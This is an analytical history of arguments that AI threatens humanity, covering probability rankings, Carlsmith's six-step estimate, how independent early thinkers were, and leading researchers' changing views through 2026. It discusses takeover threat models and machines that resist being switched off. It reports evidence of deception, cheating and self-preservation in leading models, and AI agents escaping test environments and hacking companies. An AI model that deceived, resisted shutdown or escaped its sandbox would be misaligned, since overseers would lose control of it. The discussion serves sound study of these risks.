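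This answers Gebru and Torres better than it answers Ahmed and her colleagues, whose argument requires only a shared network, not a shared ideology. Campos and Schiff, who are less hostile to the field, also note that only a minority of staff at its two pioneering institutes had a background in technical AI research, and that much of its work appeared on forums without formal peer review. Mistakes could spread easily in such a setting. But the donors' influence does not show whether Omohundro's argument about the chess robot is sound, and some of the field's most prominent signatories had neither joined the community nor adopted its conclusions. LeCun, for example, signed the 2015 letter and spent the following years arguing against its organisers' fears.

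## How AI came to top the lists of existential risks, 1996 to 2022

Butler, Wiener and Vinge argued that machines might displace humanity, but they did not estimate how likely this was or compare it with the danger from war or disease. Philosophers and scientists made those comparisons when they tried to list everything that might end humanity. Computers were one of more than twenty dangers on such a list in 1996, and by 2020 AI ranked first on another, with an estimated probability of one in ten.

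### From lists to rankings

The philosopher John Leslie drew up the 1996 list for his book *The End of the World*. In *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review for Times Higher Education, the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell reports that the list begins with nuclear war, biological warfare and other well-known dangers. "Disasters connected with computers" come much later, in a group that also includes annihilation by extraterrestrials and an unwillingness to rear children.

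Leslie (1996) gave computers more weight in *The end is nigh*, an article he wrote shortly before the book came out. He thought self-copying nanotechnology was probably two or three centuries away, whereas ordinary computers already helped to control nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might fail catastrophically. He reported that AI researchers often expected computers to overtake people in the coming century, and that several thought it might be good if they then replaced everyone. Leslie objected that even very clever computers might never be conscious, in which case their lives would not be worth living.

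He gave no probability for any of this, only for human extinction from any cause within 500 years. He first put that at about 5 per cent, which he called a "guesstimate", then raised it to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument. The argument starts from his estimate that roughly one in ten of all the people ever born are alive now. People living today have an ordinary place in human history if humanity dies out soon, but if it lasts for many more centuries, perhaps only one person in 10,000 will have lived when we did. Leslie reasoned that we should hesitate to think ourselves so exceptional, and so should take an early end more seriously.

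Applied in full, the argument would give a much higher figure than Leslie's. On his numbers, finding ourselves alive now is 1,000 times as likely if the end is near. Multiplying his original odds of 5 to 95 by 1,000 makes extinction about 98 per cent likely. He must have discounted the argument heavily, and in the book he put the chance of surviving the five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bracewell complained that Leslie had assessed the dangers one by one but had not combined them, and was "telling us merely what he feels inclined to say".

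Six years later, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) ranked the dangers roughly by probability. Among sudden disasters that could wipe out intelligent life, "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down.

Bostrom thought that putting the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent "would be misguided", but he gave no time frame and no separate figure for AI. He also warned of "good-story bias", the tendency to overrate dangers that would make a good film, such as an invasion of robot warriors. He wanted superintelligence to arrive early because it might protect people from other dangers, including nanotechnology.

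The astronomer Martin Rees gave AI less room in *Our Final Century* (2003). Tickell, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes the book's verdict that the odds are "no better than 50-50" that our present civilisation will survive the century. Later writers have listed this figure beside estimates of existential risk, although a civilisation can collapse and leave many survivors. The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* includes super-intelligent robots among the book's threats and calls the odds "pretty much guesswork". The philosopher Grayling, in *Apocalypse Now*, summed up the book's dangers as nuclear, biological and environmental. Rees later gave AI more weight, writing in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015) that concerns about advanced AI were rising on the agenda, "and rightly".

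The American judge Richard Posner also mentioned superintelligent robots in *Catastrophe* (2004), but concentrated on asteroids, bioterrorism, global warming and accidents in particle accelerators.

### AI gets its own figure

In July 2008 Oxford hosted a conference on global catastrophic risks. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), published the same month, 25 experts discussed AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked people at the conference to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median for extinction by superintelligent AI was 5 per cent, the same as for nanotechnology weapons and higher than for any other danger. The median was 4 per cent for all wars together, 2 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 1 per cent for nuclear war. For extinction from any cause,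 it was 19 per cent.

The participants put the chance that AI would kill at least a million people at 10 per cent, lower than for any other danger except a nanotechnology accident. AI still came top because they expected so few people to survive a serious AI disaster. Their median estimate was 5 per cent both for AI killing at least a billion people and for AI causing extinction. For a natural pandemic, the medians were 5 per cent for at least a billion deaths and 0.05 per cent for extinction. The questions were separate, so dividing one answer by another gives only a rough idea of how lethal participants thought each danger was. But the pattern fits the claim that a machine, unlike a virus, could work against people's attempts to recover.

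Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, although some people may have left a question blank because they thought the chance was zero. They also warned of "unpacking bias", in which people give a danger more weight when a questionnaire names it separately. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to worry about them more than most people do.

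Organisations that listed AI as a risk did not always make it a priority. The Global Challenges Foundation counted it among twelve global risks, but said its own work focused particularly on climate change, other environmental damage and political violence.

### One in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the probability of each major risk. Like Bostrom, he counted permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes alongside extinction. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. "Unaligned" AI accounted for most of this, at one in ten. He put engineered pandemics at one in 30, nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each, and asteroids and comets at one in a million.

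In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained how he thought about his 10 per cent figure for AI. He saw about a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that they would then lose control of their future. He based the 50 per cent on what he took to be the overall view of AI experts, but the 20 per cent was his own judgement.

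Ord had much firmer evidence about natural dangers than about AI, because humans have survived natural dangers for about 2,000 centuries but have no similar record of living alongside machines more intelligent than people. If natural dangers had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 500 million, so the real risk must be far lower.

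Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3 to 30 per cent. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA thought even this range surprisingly narrow. MichaelA also noticed that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers, so it is unclear whether an AI system that faithfully obeys a dictator would count. The estimates assume that people will make serious efforts to reduce the risks. Ord thought the total risk would be about twice as high if they carried on as usual.

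AI rose in the rankings partly because concern about nanotechnology declined. Nanotechnology headed Bostrom's ranking in 2002 and tied with AI in the 2008 survey, but Ord grouped it with "other" man-made risks, whose combined probability he put at one in 50. The forum user gavintaylor reported seeing very little discussion of nanotechnology as an existential risk since 2018 (*gavintaylor's shortform*). The estimate for AI doubled between the survey and Ord's book, though Ord's wider definition of catastrophe may explain some of that increase.

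| Date | Author | Bad outcome | Time horizon | AI | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Leslie | Human extinction | 500 years | No figure | 40% in his article, about 30% in his book |
| 2002 | Bostrom | Extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or permanent and drastic loss of its potential | None given | No figure | At least 25% |
| 2003 | Rees | End of present civilisation | To 2100 | No figure | At least 50% |
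| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom (survey medians) | Human extinction | To 2100 | 5% | 19% |
| 2020 | Ord | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 100 years | 10% | About 17% |
| 2021 | Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | To 2070 | About 5% | Not estimated |
| 2022 | Carlsmith, revised | As in 2021 | To 2070 | More than 10% | Not estimated |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly. If the risk stays constant over the 500 years, Leslie's 30 to 40 per cent comes to about 7 to 10 per cent a century, which is lower than Ord's 17 per cent.

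### Multiplying six guesses

Ord reached his AI figure by multiplying two numbers, whereas Carlsmith, in his argument about the years to 2070, multiplied six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

This method helps people find where they disagree, which they might never discover if they argued only about the total. The third number, for instance, is an engineering estimate of the chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. A reader who thinks this is 10 per cent rather than 40 per cent, and accepts the other numbers, gets a total of about 1.3 per cent.

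But the product is very sensitive to small changes in the same direction. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five numbers raises the total from 5 to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8 per cent. Hardly anyone could justify choosing 40 per cent over 50 per cent for a step that depends on technology nobody has built, yet differences of that size across five steps can change the total more than sixfold. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, he got totals from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. He raised that estimate in May 2022 without publishing new figures for the six steps.

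Each number after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, which people also find hard to imagine. Carlsmith's fifth number is the chance that AI systems disempower nearly everyone after causing more than a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, people have probably had warnings and failed to act on them adequately. Someone who pictures the present world when answering will probably give too low a number.

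Jenner made this criticism of a later analysis that multiplied survey answers, and added that many people choose numbers near 50 per cent because anything else feels overconfident. Six steps that must all happen, at 50 per cent each, give a total of 1.6 per cent, whereas six independent routes to disaster, at 50 per cent each, give 98 per cent. The total can therefore depend as much on how the question is divided up as on what people believe.

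Carlsmith tested for this by cutting the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, because he already knew the answer from the longer version. He also pointed out that a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two to allow for such cases.

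### Whether to give numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such forecasts. They accept that conclusive evidence of an existential risk might come too late, but point out that governments have to choose which possible dangers to address and do not worry much about alien invasions. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal explains why past data are little help. A forecast based on the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would apply to today's technology, and people are worried about future systems.

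Ranking dangers by estimated probability can make the top one look more likely than it is, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and people's estimates range from ten times too low to ten times too high, with the errors spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The top danger will then typically look about seven times as likely as it is, because it has the largest upward error. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulated the effect with much larger errors and found that the top danger was typically overestimated more than 50,000-fold. Milder assumptions reduced this to a little over 100-fold.

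The size of the effect depends almost entirely on how wrong one assumes the estimates are, and titotal disclaims any expertise in the subject. Still, the curse is a reason for suspicion when the most poorly understood danger ranks first, as nanotechnology did in 2002.

Ord and Carlsmith reply that people who refuse to give a number are still guessing. Carlsmith writes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when we make no forecast. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe is acting as if the chance were very small, or as if it could do nothing to help. *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk* recommends using words instead because, it says, a hard number suggests certainty its author does not have. Ord answers that "grave risk" could mean anything from 1 to 99 per cent, and he would rather give figures that others can correct.

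This is a good reason for someone with an opinion to state it as a number, but it does not make the number reliable enough to set a budget or justify a ban. Ord thought great precision was often unnecessary, because someone who put the risk from AI at one in 100 should still treat it as a global priority. But that estimate is fairly close to his own. If Ord's figure were 50,000 times too high, the risk would be one in 500,000, and his argument for making AI the first priority would fail.

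## How independent the arguments were

Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates rest on judgement, and people often defend that judgement by pointing to the many thinkers who have worried about intelligent machines since 1863. The list would be more impressive if those thinkers had reached their conclusions separately, but most did not. Citations, letters and friendships connect nearly every well-known warning to an earlier one, though Wiener's and Omohundro's reasoning seems to have been largely their own.

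Muehlhauser took a similar view in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, his 2012 timeline. He wrote that the ideas grew and changed as they passed "from mind to mind" over many decades, rather than coming all at once to a few great men.

### Who had read whom

When Turing told radio listeners in 1951 to expect machines to take control, he referred them to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, traces Butler's influence on him further back. Turing's 1950 paper cites "The Book of the Machines", the part of *Erewhon* that Butler developed from his 1863 letter. Turing's mother remembered that he was particularly fond of the novel in his late teens, and thought it had possibly set him thinking about building an intelligent machine.

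Wiener also knew Butler's prediction and mentioned it twice in his 1960 essay. According to Freethink, press coverage treated him as a new and better-educated Butler. Wiener in turn influenced others, including Versenyi, who in 1974 started from Wiener's remark that we want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient. Versenyi concluded that people could make robots perfectly safe only if people knew all their own purposes and needs, including any future ones. Asimov's laws of robotics would not help, because a robot told never to harm people would still have to know what harms them.

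Good had known Turing since the war, when he was the main statistician at Bletchley Park under Turing and later Max Newman, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. Chess Programming Wiki quotes Good's recollection that he and Turing discussed chess-playing machines in 1941, and that he raised the subject again in a 1948 letter to Turing. Michie, who tried to organise research on the dangers in the 1970s, was another Bletchley friend. Good and Turing may have influenced each other. In 1951, the year of Turing's broadcasts, Good wrote that a machine would probably become man's intellectual superior once it could do its own programming, as Muehlhauser noted in a comment under *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

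Vinge listed 30 sources for his 1993 paper. They include Good's 1965 paper, books by Drexler, Moravec and Minsky, and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memory of a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human history. He did not list Turing, Wiener or Butler, but at least nine of his sources are stories or novels. One is Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which people have outlawed thinking machines after a war called the Butlerian Jihad. Readers commonly take that name as a reference to Samuel Butler, so Butler's idea may have reached Vinge through fiction.

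Vinge's list also shows how easily people lose track of where they got an idea. He clearly remembered hearing in the 1960s about Good's rule that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. He could not find the source, so he printed a request for help in place of a citation.

In the 1990s much of the discussion moved to the extropians mailing list, which began in 1991 for people who hoped to use technology to overcome ordinary human limits. Muehlhauser describes hundreds of discussions there, containing ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later developed in public. The subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. Muehlhauser could collect posts only from 1998 onwards, and another forum member found some from 1996 and 1997. Historians therefore can't easily work out who first proposed what while Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's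 generation was forming its views.

| Writer | Earlier influence | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950–51 | Butler | Lists "The Book of the Machines" in a paper and names *Erewhon* in a talk |
| Wiener, 1960 | Butler | Refers to his prediction that machines would dominate people |
| Good, 1959–65 | Turing | Worked under him, wrote to him and opens the 1962 essay with him |
| Michie, 1972 | Good | Was his friend and circulated his 1965 paper |
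| Versenyi, 1974 | Wiener, Asimov | Discusses both |
| Minsky, 1984 | Williamson, Vinge | Uses Williamson's robots as an example in an epilogue to Vinge's story |
| Vinge, 1993 | Good, von Neumann, Drexler, Moravec, Minsky | Cites all five, von Neumann through Ulam |
| Joy, 2000 | Kurzweil, Moravec | Dates his worry to a talk with Kurzweil and draws on Moravec |
| Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Each other | Used the same mailing list |
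| Bostrom, 2012 | Omohundro | Credits him with the idea behind instrumental convergence |
| Russell, 2014 | Good | Credits him in a joint newspaper article |

A link in the table shows that someone had the chance to learn an idea from another person, but not that they did. Some people may have worked out the argument before they found the earlier writer.

### The best candidates

Wiener has the strongest claim to independence. He shared Butler's conclusion but based it on the danger of a machine that pursues a badly stated purpose, which Butler's letter does not mention. He built that argument from checkers programs, the neurology of people who cannot feel where their limbs are, and old stories about wishes.

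Wiener also began worrying early. In a passage that Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reproduces, he recalls that the possibilities of automation, for good and evil, had occurred to him long before the atomic bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, which was itself years before Turing's broadcasts. But the passage is about automatic factories and mechanical slaves, and refers to the dominance of machines that Butler had imagined. It is therefore better evidence of when Wiener began to worry than of when he thought of goal misspecification, which appears in his 1949 essay about the monkey's paw. Williamson had published his story about over-protective robots two years before that essay, so Wiener was not the first to see this problem.

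Later writers may have rediscovered Wiener's argument without knowing it was his. The forum post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes a "strong overlap" between his paper and themes already discussed on LessWrong. Its writer would have had little reason to mention this if everyone on the forum had learned the argument from Wiener. But they could have absorbed it indirectly, for instance from Minsky or from the old stories Wiener used.

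Omohundro started from economics. His chess robot protects itself because it compares plans by their expected value, and according to the LessWrong Wiki, he drew on von Neumann's theory of rational choice. Butler and Wiener had not used any similar theory.

It is less clear that Omohundro reached his conclusion independently. Six years earlier, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* had described subgoals that appear without anyone designing them. Goertzel wrote an endorsement for that work and later co-edited the conference volume that included Omohundro's paper. The idea was already familiar to people in Omohundro's field, though this does not prove that he had read Yudkowsky.

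Omohundro later stated the argument in one sentence. A bright person could easily think of an argument that short independently, or could hear it in a few seconds of conversation that left no record for historians.

Russell has a weaker claim to independence. The newspaper article he co-wrote in 2014 credits Good, and his coffee-fetching robot makes the same point as Omohundro's chess robot. The most original part of *Human Compatible* (2019) is his proposal for machines that are unsure what people want, which is a remedy for the danger rather than a separate reason to believe in it.

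Russell's agreement is still some evidence for the argument, because he knew AI well enough to find mistakes in it. The same is true of Bengio's. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, he went from roughly "this is nonsense" to calling the risk a valid concern, years before his own public warnings. Sceptics who change their minds may have judged the argument independently, even though they didn't come up with it themselves.

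### Stories as a shared source

People who have never read one another may have grown up with the same stories. Wiener's essay mentions the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until he nearly drowns, and the genie that a fisherman lets out of a bottle in the *Arabian Nights*. He observed that magic in such tales usually follows requests literally. Anyone who knows them may naturally expect a powerful servant to carry out a wish disastrously. Many people could then reach Wiener's conclusion about machines separately, without having learned much about machines.

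Newspapers could have had a similar effect. *Mocking AI Panic* (Proudfoot, 2015) quotes press reports from the mid-1940s warning that the new electronic brains might turn from "the controlled monster" into "the monster in control". British and American scientists who wrote about machine takeover a few years later were therefore discussing an idea the public had already heard.

Fiction clearly influenced several of them. Good complained that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed how to control an ultraintelligent machine, and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" (quoted in the blog post *Good 1964*). Vinge thought science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the effect of the coming Singularity, because they could no longer imagine what would follow it. To show that awareness of the danger had spread between the 1960s and 1980s, he cited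 three stories and a magazine column, and he had written two of the four himself.

Scientists influenced fiction as well. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and Virginia Tech, where he later taught, presumes that the film's computer HAL owed much to him. Someone who began to worry about AI after seeing *2001* might therefore mistake Good's own concern for independent confirmation.

A story can suggest an idea that has better support elsewhere. Computers do follow instructions literally, and Wiener had evidence that a checkers program could find strategies its maker did not understand. Good's claim that a machine could design better machines depends on what designing requires, and would be just as strong or weak if nobody had written *R.U.R.* Fiction is a better explanation for the belief that robots will resent their masters and rebel, a belief that Yudkowsky and Omohundro both rejected.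 It may also make any takeover seem more probable than it is, the "good-story bias" that Bostrom warned about.

### How much agreement is worth

Statisticians can calculate how far shared mistakes reduce the value of extra opinions. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, each with errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if *r* is 1, they all make the same mistake. Averaging their estimates multiplies the variance, which measures the likely size of the error, by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Averaging *m* people with unrelated errors multiplies it by 1/*m*. Setting these equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

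*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten opinions with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.8 independent ones (10/5.5). Adding people hardly helps, since a thousand opinions with the same correlation are still worth just under two. If the correlation is only 0.1, ten opinions are worth about 5.3, so finding a few people with a different background can be more useful than finding hundreds more with the same one.

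Another calculation shows how shared sources affect belief. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent probability that AI threatens human survival, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each independent witness is twice as likely to give the warning if the danger is real as if it is not. Each witness's warning then doubles the odds.

| Number of separate sources | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
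| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Two | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Five | 32 to 9 | 78% |

Five witnesses who all drew on the same two sources should therefore raise the probability to only 31 per cent, whereas five independent witnesses would raise it to 78 per cent. Turing, Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom may be witnesses of the first kind. Turing and Good knew each other, Vinge cited Good, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom posted to the same mailing list.

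Both calculations use illustrative inputs. Nobody has measured the correlation between these writers' errors, and the starting figure of 10 per cent is only an example. Doubling the odds is also generous to the early writers. Butler had never seen a computer, and would probably have written his letter whether or not machines were going to become dangerous a century or two later. Even independent witnesses add little if each has weak evidence. If five of them each raise the odds by a tenth, a probability of 10 per cent rises to about 15 per cent.

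### Independent people and independent arguments

An argument has the same weaknesses even if two people think of it separately. Thorstad objects that an agent may value power without wanting it enough to ruin humanity. If he is right, Yudkowsky's account of unplanned subgoals and Omohundro's chess robot both fail to show that catastrophe is likely, even if the two men reached their arguments independently. One person can also make several independent arguments. Good argued that machines could improve themselves and that they could stop people from switching them off, and a reader can accept either claim without the other.

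If other people can check every step of an argument, it matters little who thought of it. Mathematicians trust calculus because they can check the proofs, not because Newton and Leibniz both found it. The case for fearing AI has some steps that people can check, such as the chess robot's arithmetic, and others that call for judgement, such as how often real machines will have goals like the robot's. Independent opinions are most useful on the steps that call for judgement.

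People who borrow an argument can also test it in a new way. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit the idea to Omohundro and Bostrom and find it "intuitively compelling", but note that the existing arguments were mainly philosophical and try to express the idea mathematically. Although they did not arrive at the idea independently, formalizing it can expose a hidden assumption that another essay on the same lines would miss.

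Separate arguments strengthen the case only if the danger each describes could lead to disaster without the others. Good wrote about machines that improve themselves, Wiener about machines given a badly stated purpose, and Omohundro about machines that resist being switched off. These are mostly parts of a single argument, because a self-improving machine is no threat if its purpose is right, and a machine with the wrong purpose is much less dangerous if people can switch it off. Butler's argument is separate, because people could become helplessly dependent on machines that had no goals at all. Cade's argument, in which rival governments each hand decisions to a machine to keep up with the others, is closer to Butler's. By this count, the many thinkers who raised the concern described roughly two routes to disaster, one in which machines resist people and one in which people willingly give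 up control.

### The pioneers who did not worry

Histories of an idea tend to list the people who had it. On the day Muehlhauser posted his timeline, a commenter called Dmytry wrote under *AI Risk & Opportunity* that he was creating a "cherry picked set", arguing that most qualified people doubted the danger. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993, where the timeline ends. Dmytry answered that nobody argues against a claim until others have made it popular, just as nobody argued against God before believers promoted the idea. Muehlhauser repeated that he would like to hear of any criticism from before 1993.

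There was some published dissent, and Muehlhauser could have given Samuel an entry for his 1960 reply to Wiener. But adding Samuel would not fully answer Dmytry's point, because most researchers who thought the danger imaginary had no reason to write about it.

If 1,000 people wrote about intelligent machines over a century, and each had a 1 per cent chance of mistakenly predicting a takeover, a diligent historian would find about ten such predictions even if there had never been any danger. To judge how strongly those ten predictions count as evidence, a reader also needs to know about the 990 people who didn't predict a takeover.

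Muehlhauser said one purpose of the timeline was to help people predict how often others reach such conclusions independently. But he included only new ideas, so the timeline is a better guide to where ideas began than to how often people rediscovered them. When a reader suggested the film *The Terminator*, he replied that it had not introduced any new ideas. Someone who reached Butler's conclusion unaided in 1950 would appear at most in a "see also" line.

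Other readers of the same history notice how little concern there was. The forum post *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks* asks why nobody wrote a book like *Superintelligence* in the 1950s. It suggests that early researchers knew powerful AI was a long way off, despite their optimistic public statements. Someone replied that the share of AI writing about risks was about the same then as now, but that the total amount of AI writing had grown a thousandfold. The reply offers no data, but if it were right, the number of warnings would have grown as much without AI researchers becoming any more worried on average.

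A survey avoids part of this problem because it also records the people who aren't worried. Michie's 1972 questionnaire is the best early example. About half of those who answered its question on machine takeover called the risk negligible, and hardly any of them appear in histories of the subject.

Historians can also quote selectively from a single text. According to Gizmodo, discussions of AI nearly always include Good's passage on the intelligence explosion but often omit his opening claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Turing's warnings present a similar problem. Proudfoot thinks Turing was gently mocking people who panicked about machines. Gonçalves finds the same serious argument in Turing's writings every year from 1947 to 1951, but thinks he hoped that intelligent machines would humble arrogant intellectuals and spread power more widely.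 On either reading, Turing expected machines to overtake people but may not have thought this would be a catastrophe.

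## Leading AI researchers change their minds or hold to them, 2022 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began warning publicly that AI might wipe out humanity, while LeCun called the idea preposterous. All three understood the technology about as well as anyone, so expertise alone cannot explain why they disagreed. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds mainly because AI had improved faster than they expected. In 2026 many more researchers spoke out, after AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked real companies.

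### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Hinton had accepted part of the argument long before he campaigned on it. In 2015 he told *The New Yorker* that less intelligent things had no good record of controlling more intelligent ones, but he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely. He told *The New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. The same week, he said that companies should not scale up their systems further "until they have understood whether they can control it" (*Fortune*, 2023). He was just as worried about misuse, and could not see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things.

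His reason was partly that chatbots such as OpenAI's GPT-4 knew far more than any one person with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, which suggested to him that their way of learning might be better than the brain's. He also argued that identical copies of a program can each learn something different and share it at once, whereas people have to explain things to one another slowly. This was equally true in 2015, but it matters more once the programs have learned something worth sharing.

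In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that somebody would find a fix in time, which he now calls motivated reasoning. He says he could not keep this up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He had already come to regard the risk as a valid concern some years earlier, apparently because of the arguments for it, but he seems to have concluded that the danger was close only after ChatGPT's release.

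Yoshua Bengio has continued to adjust his view. In *Introducing LawZero*, he explained that he founded a nonprofit research organisation in 2025 in response to evidence of deception, cheating and self-preservation in the leading models. By January 2026 he had become more optimistic, because he thought he had found a technical solution. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system with no agenda of its own that would only make honest predictions and could monitor more dangerous machines. Weeks later, in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In November he told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that society was not ready for what was coming.

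Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are more persuasive than those of people who had always been worried, because both men had strong reasons not to believe that their life's work might be a disaster. But they are old colleagues who follow the same research, so their changes of mind are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

### Three statements and who signed them

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. It warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, but did not mention extinction. Bengio and Russell signed it, but Hinton, who was still at Google, did not.

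The companies did not pause, and the letter offended some of the researchers it cited. The organisers supported their claim that AI poses "profound risks" by citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Carlsmith's report and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the harm companies were already doing.

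The extinction statement of May 2023 was much shorter and did not call for any work to stop. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that many experts found it hard to voice their most serious worries, and that a single sentence would show them how many others had the same concerns. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, followed by the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical Asilomar panel in 2009, also signed, as did several Chinese professors. A forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, notes that executives from Microsoft and Google signed but none from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist.

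In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. This time Hinton joined Bengio and Russell in signing. The institute's newsletter lists among the signatories eight Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the singer Kate Bush and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Prince Harry also signed and added a comment.

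| Date | What the signatories asked for | Where extinction comes in | Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months on the most powerful systems | Nowhere, though they mention minds that might "replace us" | None signed |
| May 2023 | That the world treat the risk as a priority | It is the whole subject | All three signed |
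| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it | Only in the introduction | None signed |

The three chief executives agreed in public that their products might cause extinction but would not sign anything that required them to stop. A cynic would expect this refusal, but it also fits the executives' stated view that a company that stops alone only hands the lead to a less careful rival.

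The number of signatures is a poor guide to expert opinion, because anyone can sign online. The pause letter has 31,810 signatures. The superintelligence statement had 71,390 at one count, including 5,000 from another organisation's petition, and the institute's site later listed 134,015. Bengio's and Hinton's signatures are more informative, because readers can compare them with the two men's earlier views.

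### The case for near-certain doom

A month before the 2025 statement, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train a modern AI by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than by designing its motives, and that the AI ends up with strange drives that happened to earn rewards.

1. What such a machine wants most will almost certainly not be a world with people in it.
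2. If it is a superintelligence, it will be able to get what it wants.
3. So everyone will die, whichever company or country builds it.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to stop the work everywhere. In *The Problem*, MIRI puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not act soon. Yudkowsky was far more optimistic in 2001, when he thought that only gross stupidity would lead anyone to build a machine with a disastrous goal.

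Step 1 is the hardest to establish. Companies train their systems on vast amounts of human writing and then train them to behave like a helpful person, so the systems' drives may be more human than the book suggests. Even a machine with strange drives might care about people a little. Bengio and Hinton do not need step 1 to be nearly certain, because they think a much smaller chance would be reason enough to stop and check.

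### What researchers said in interviews

Public statements leave out people who would rather not sign. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports anonymous interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The interviews covered machines that could do AI research, the modern version of Good's machine that designs better machines. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

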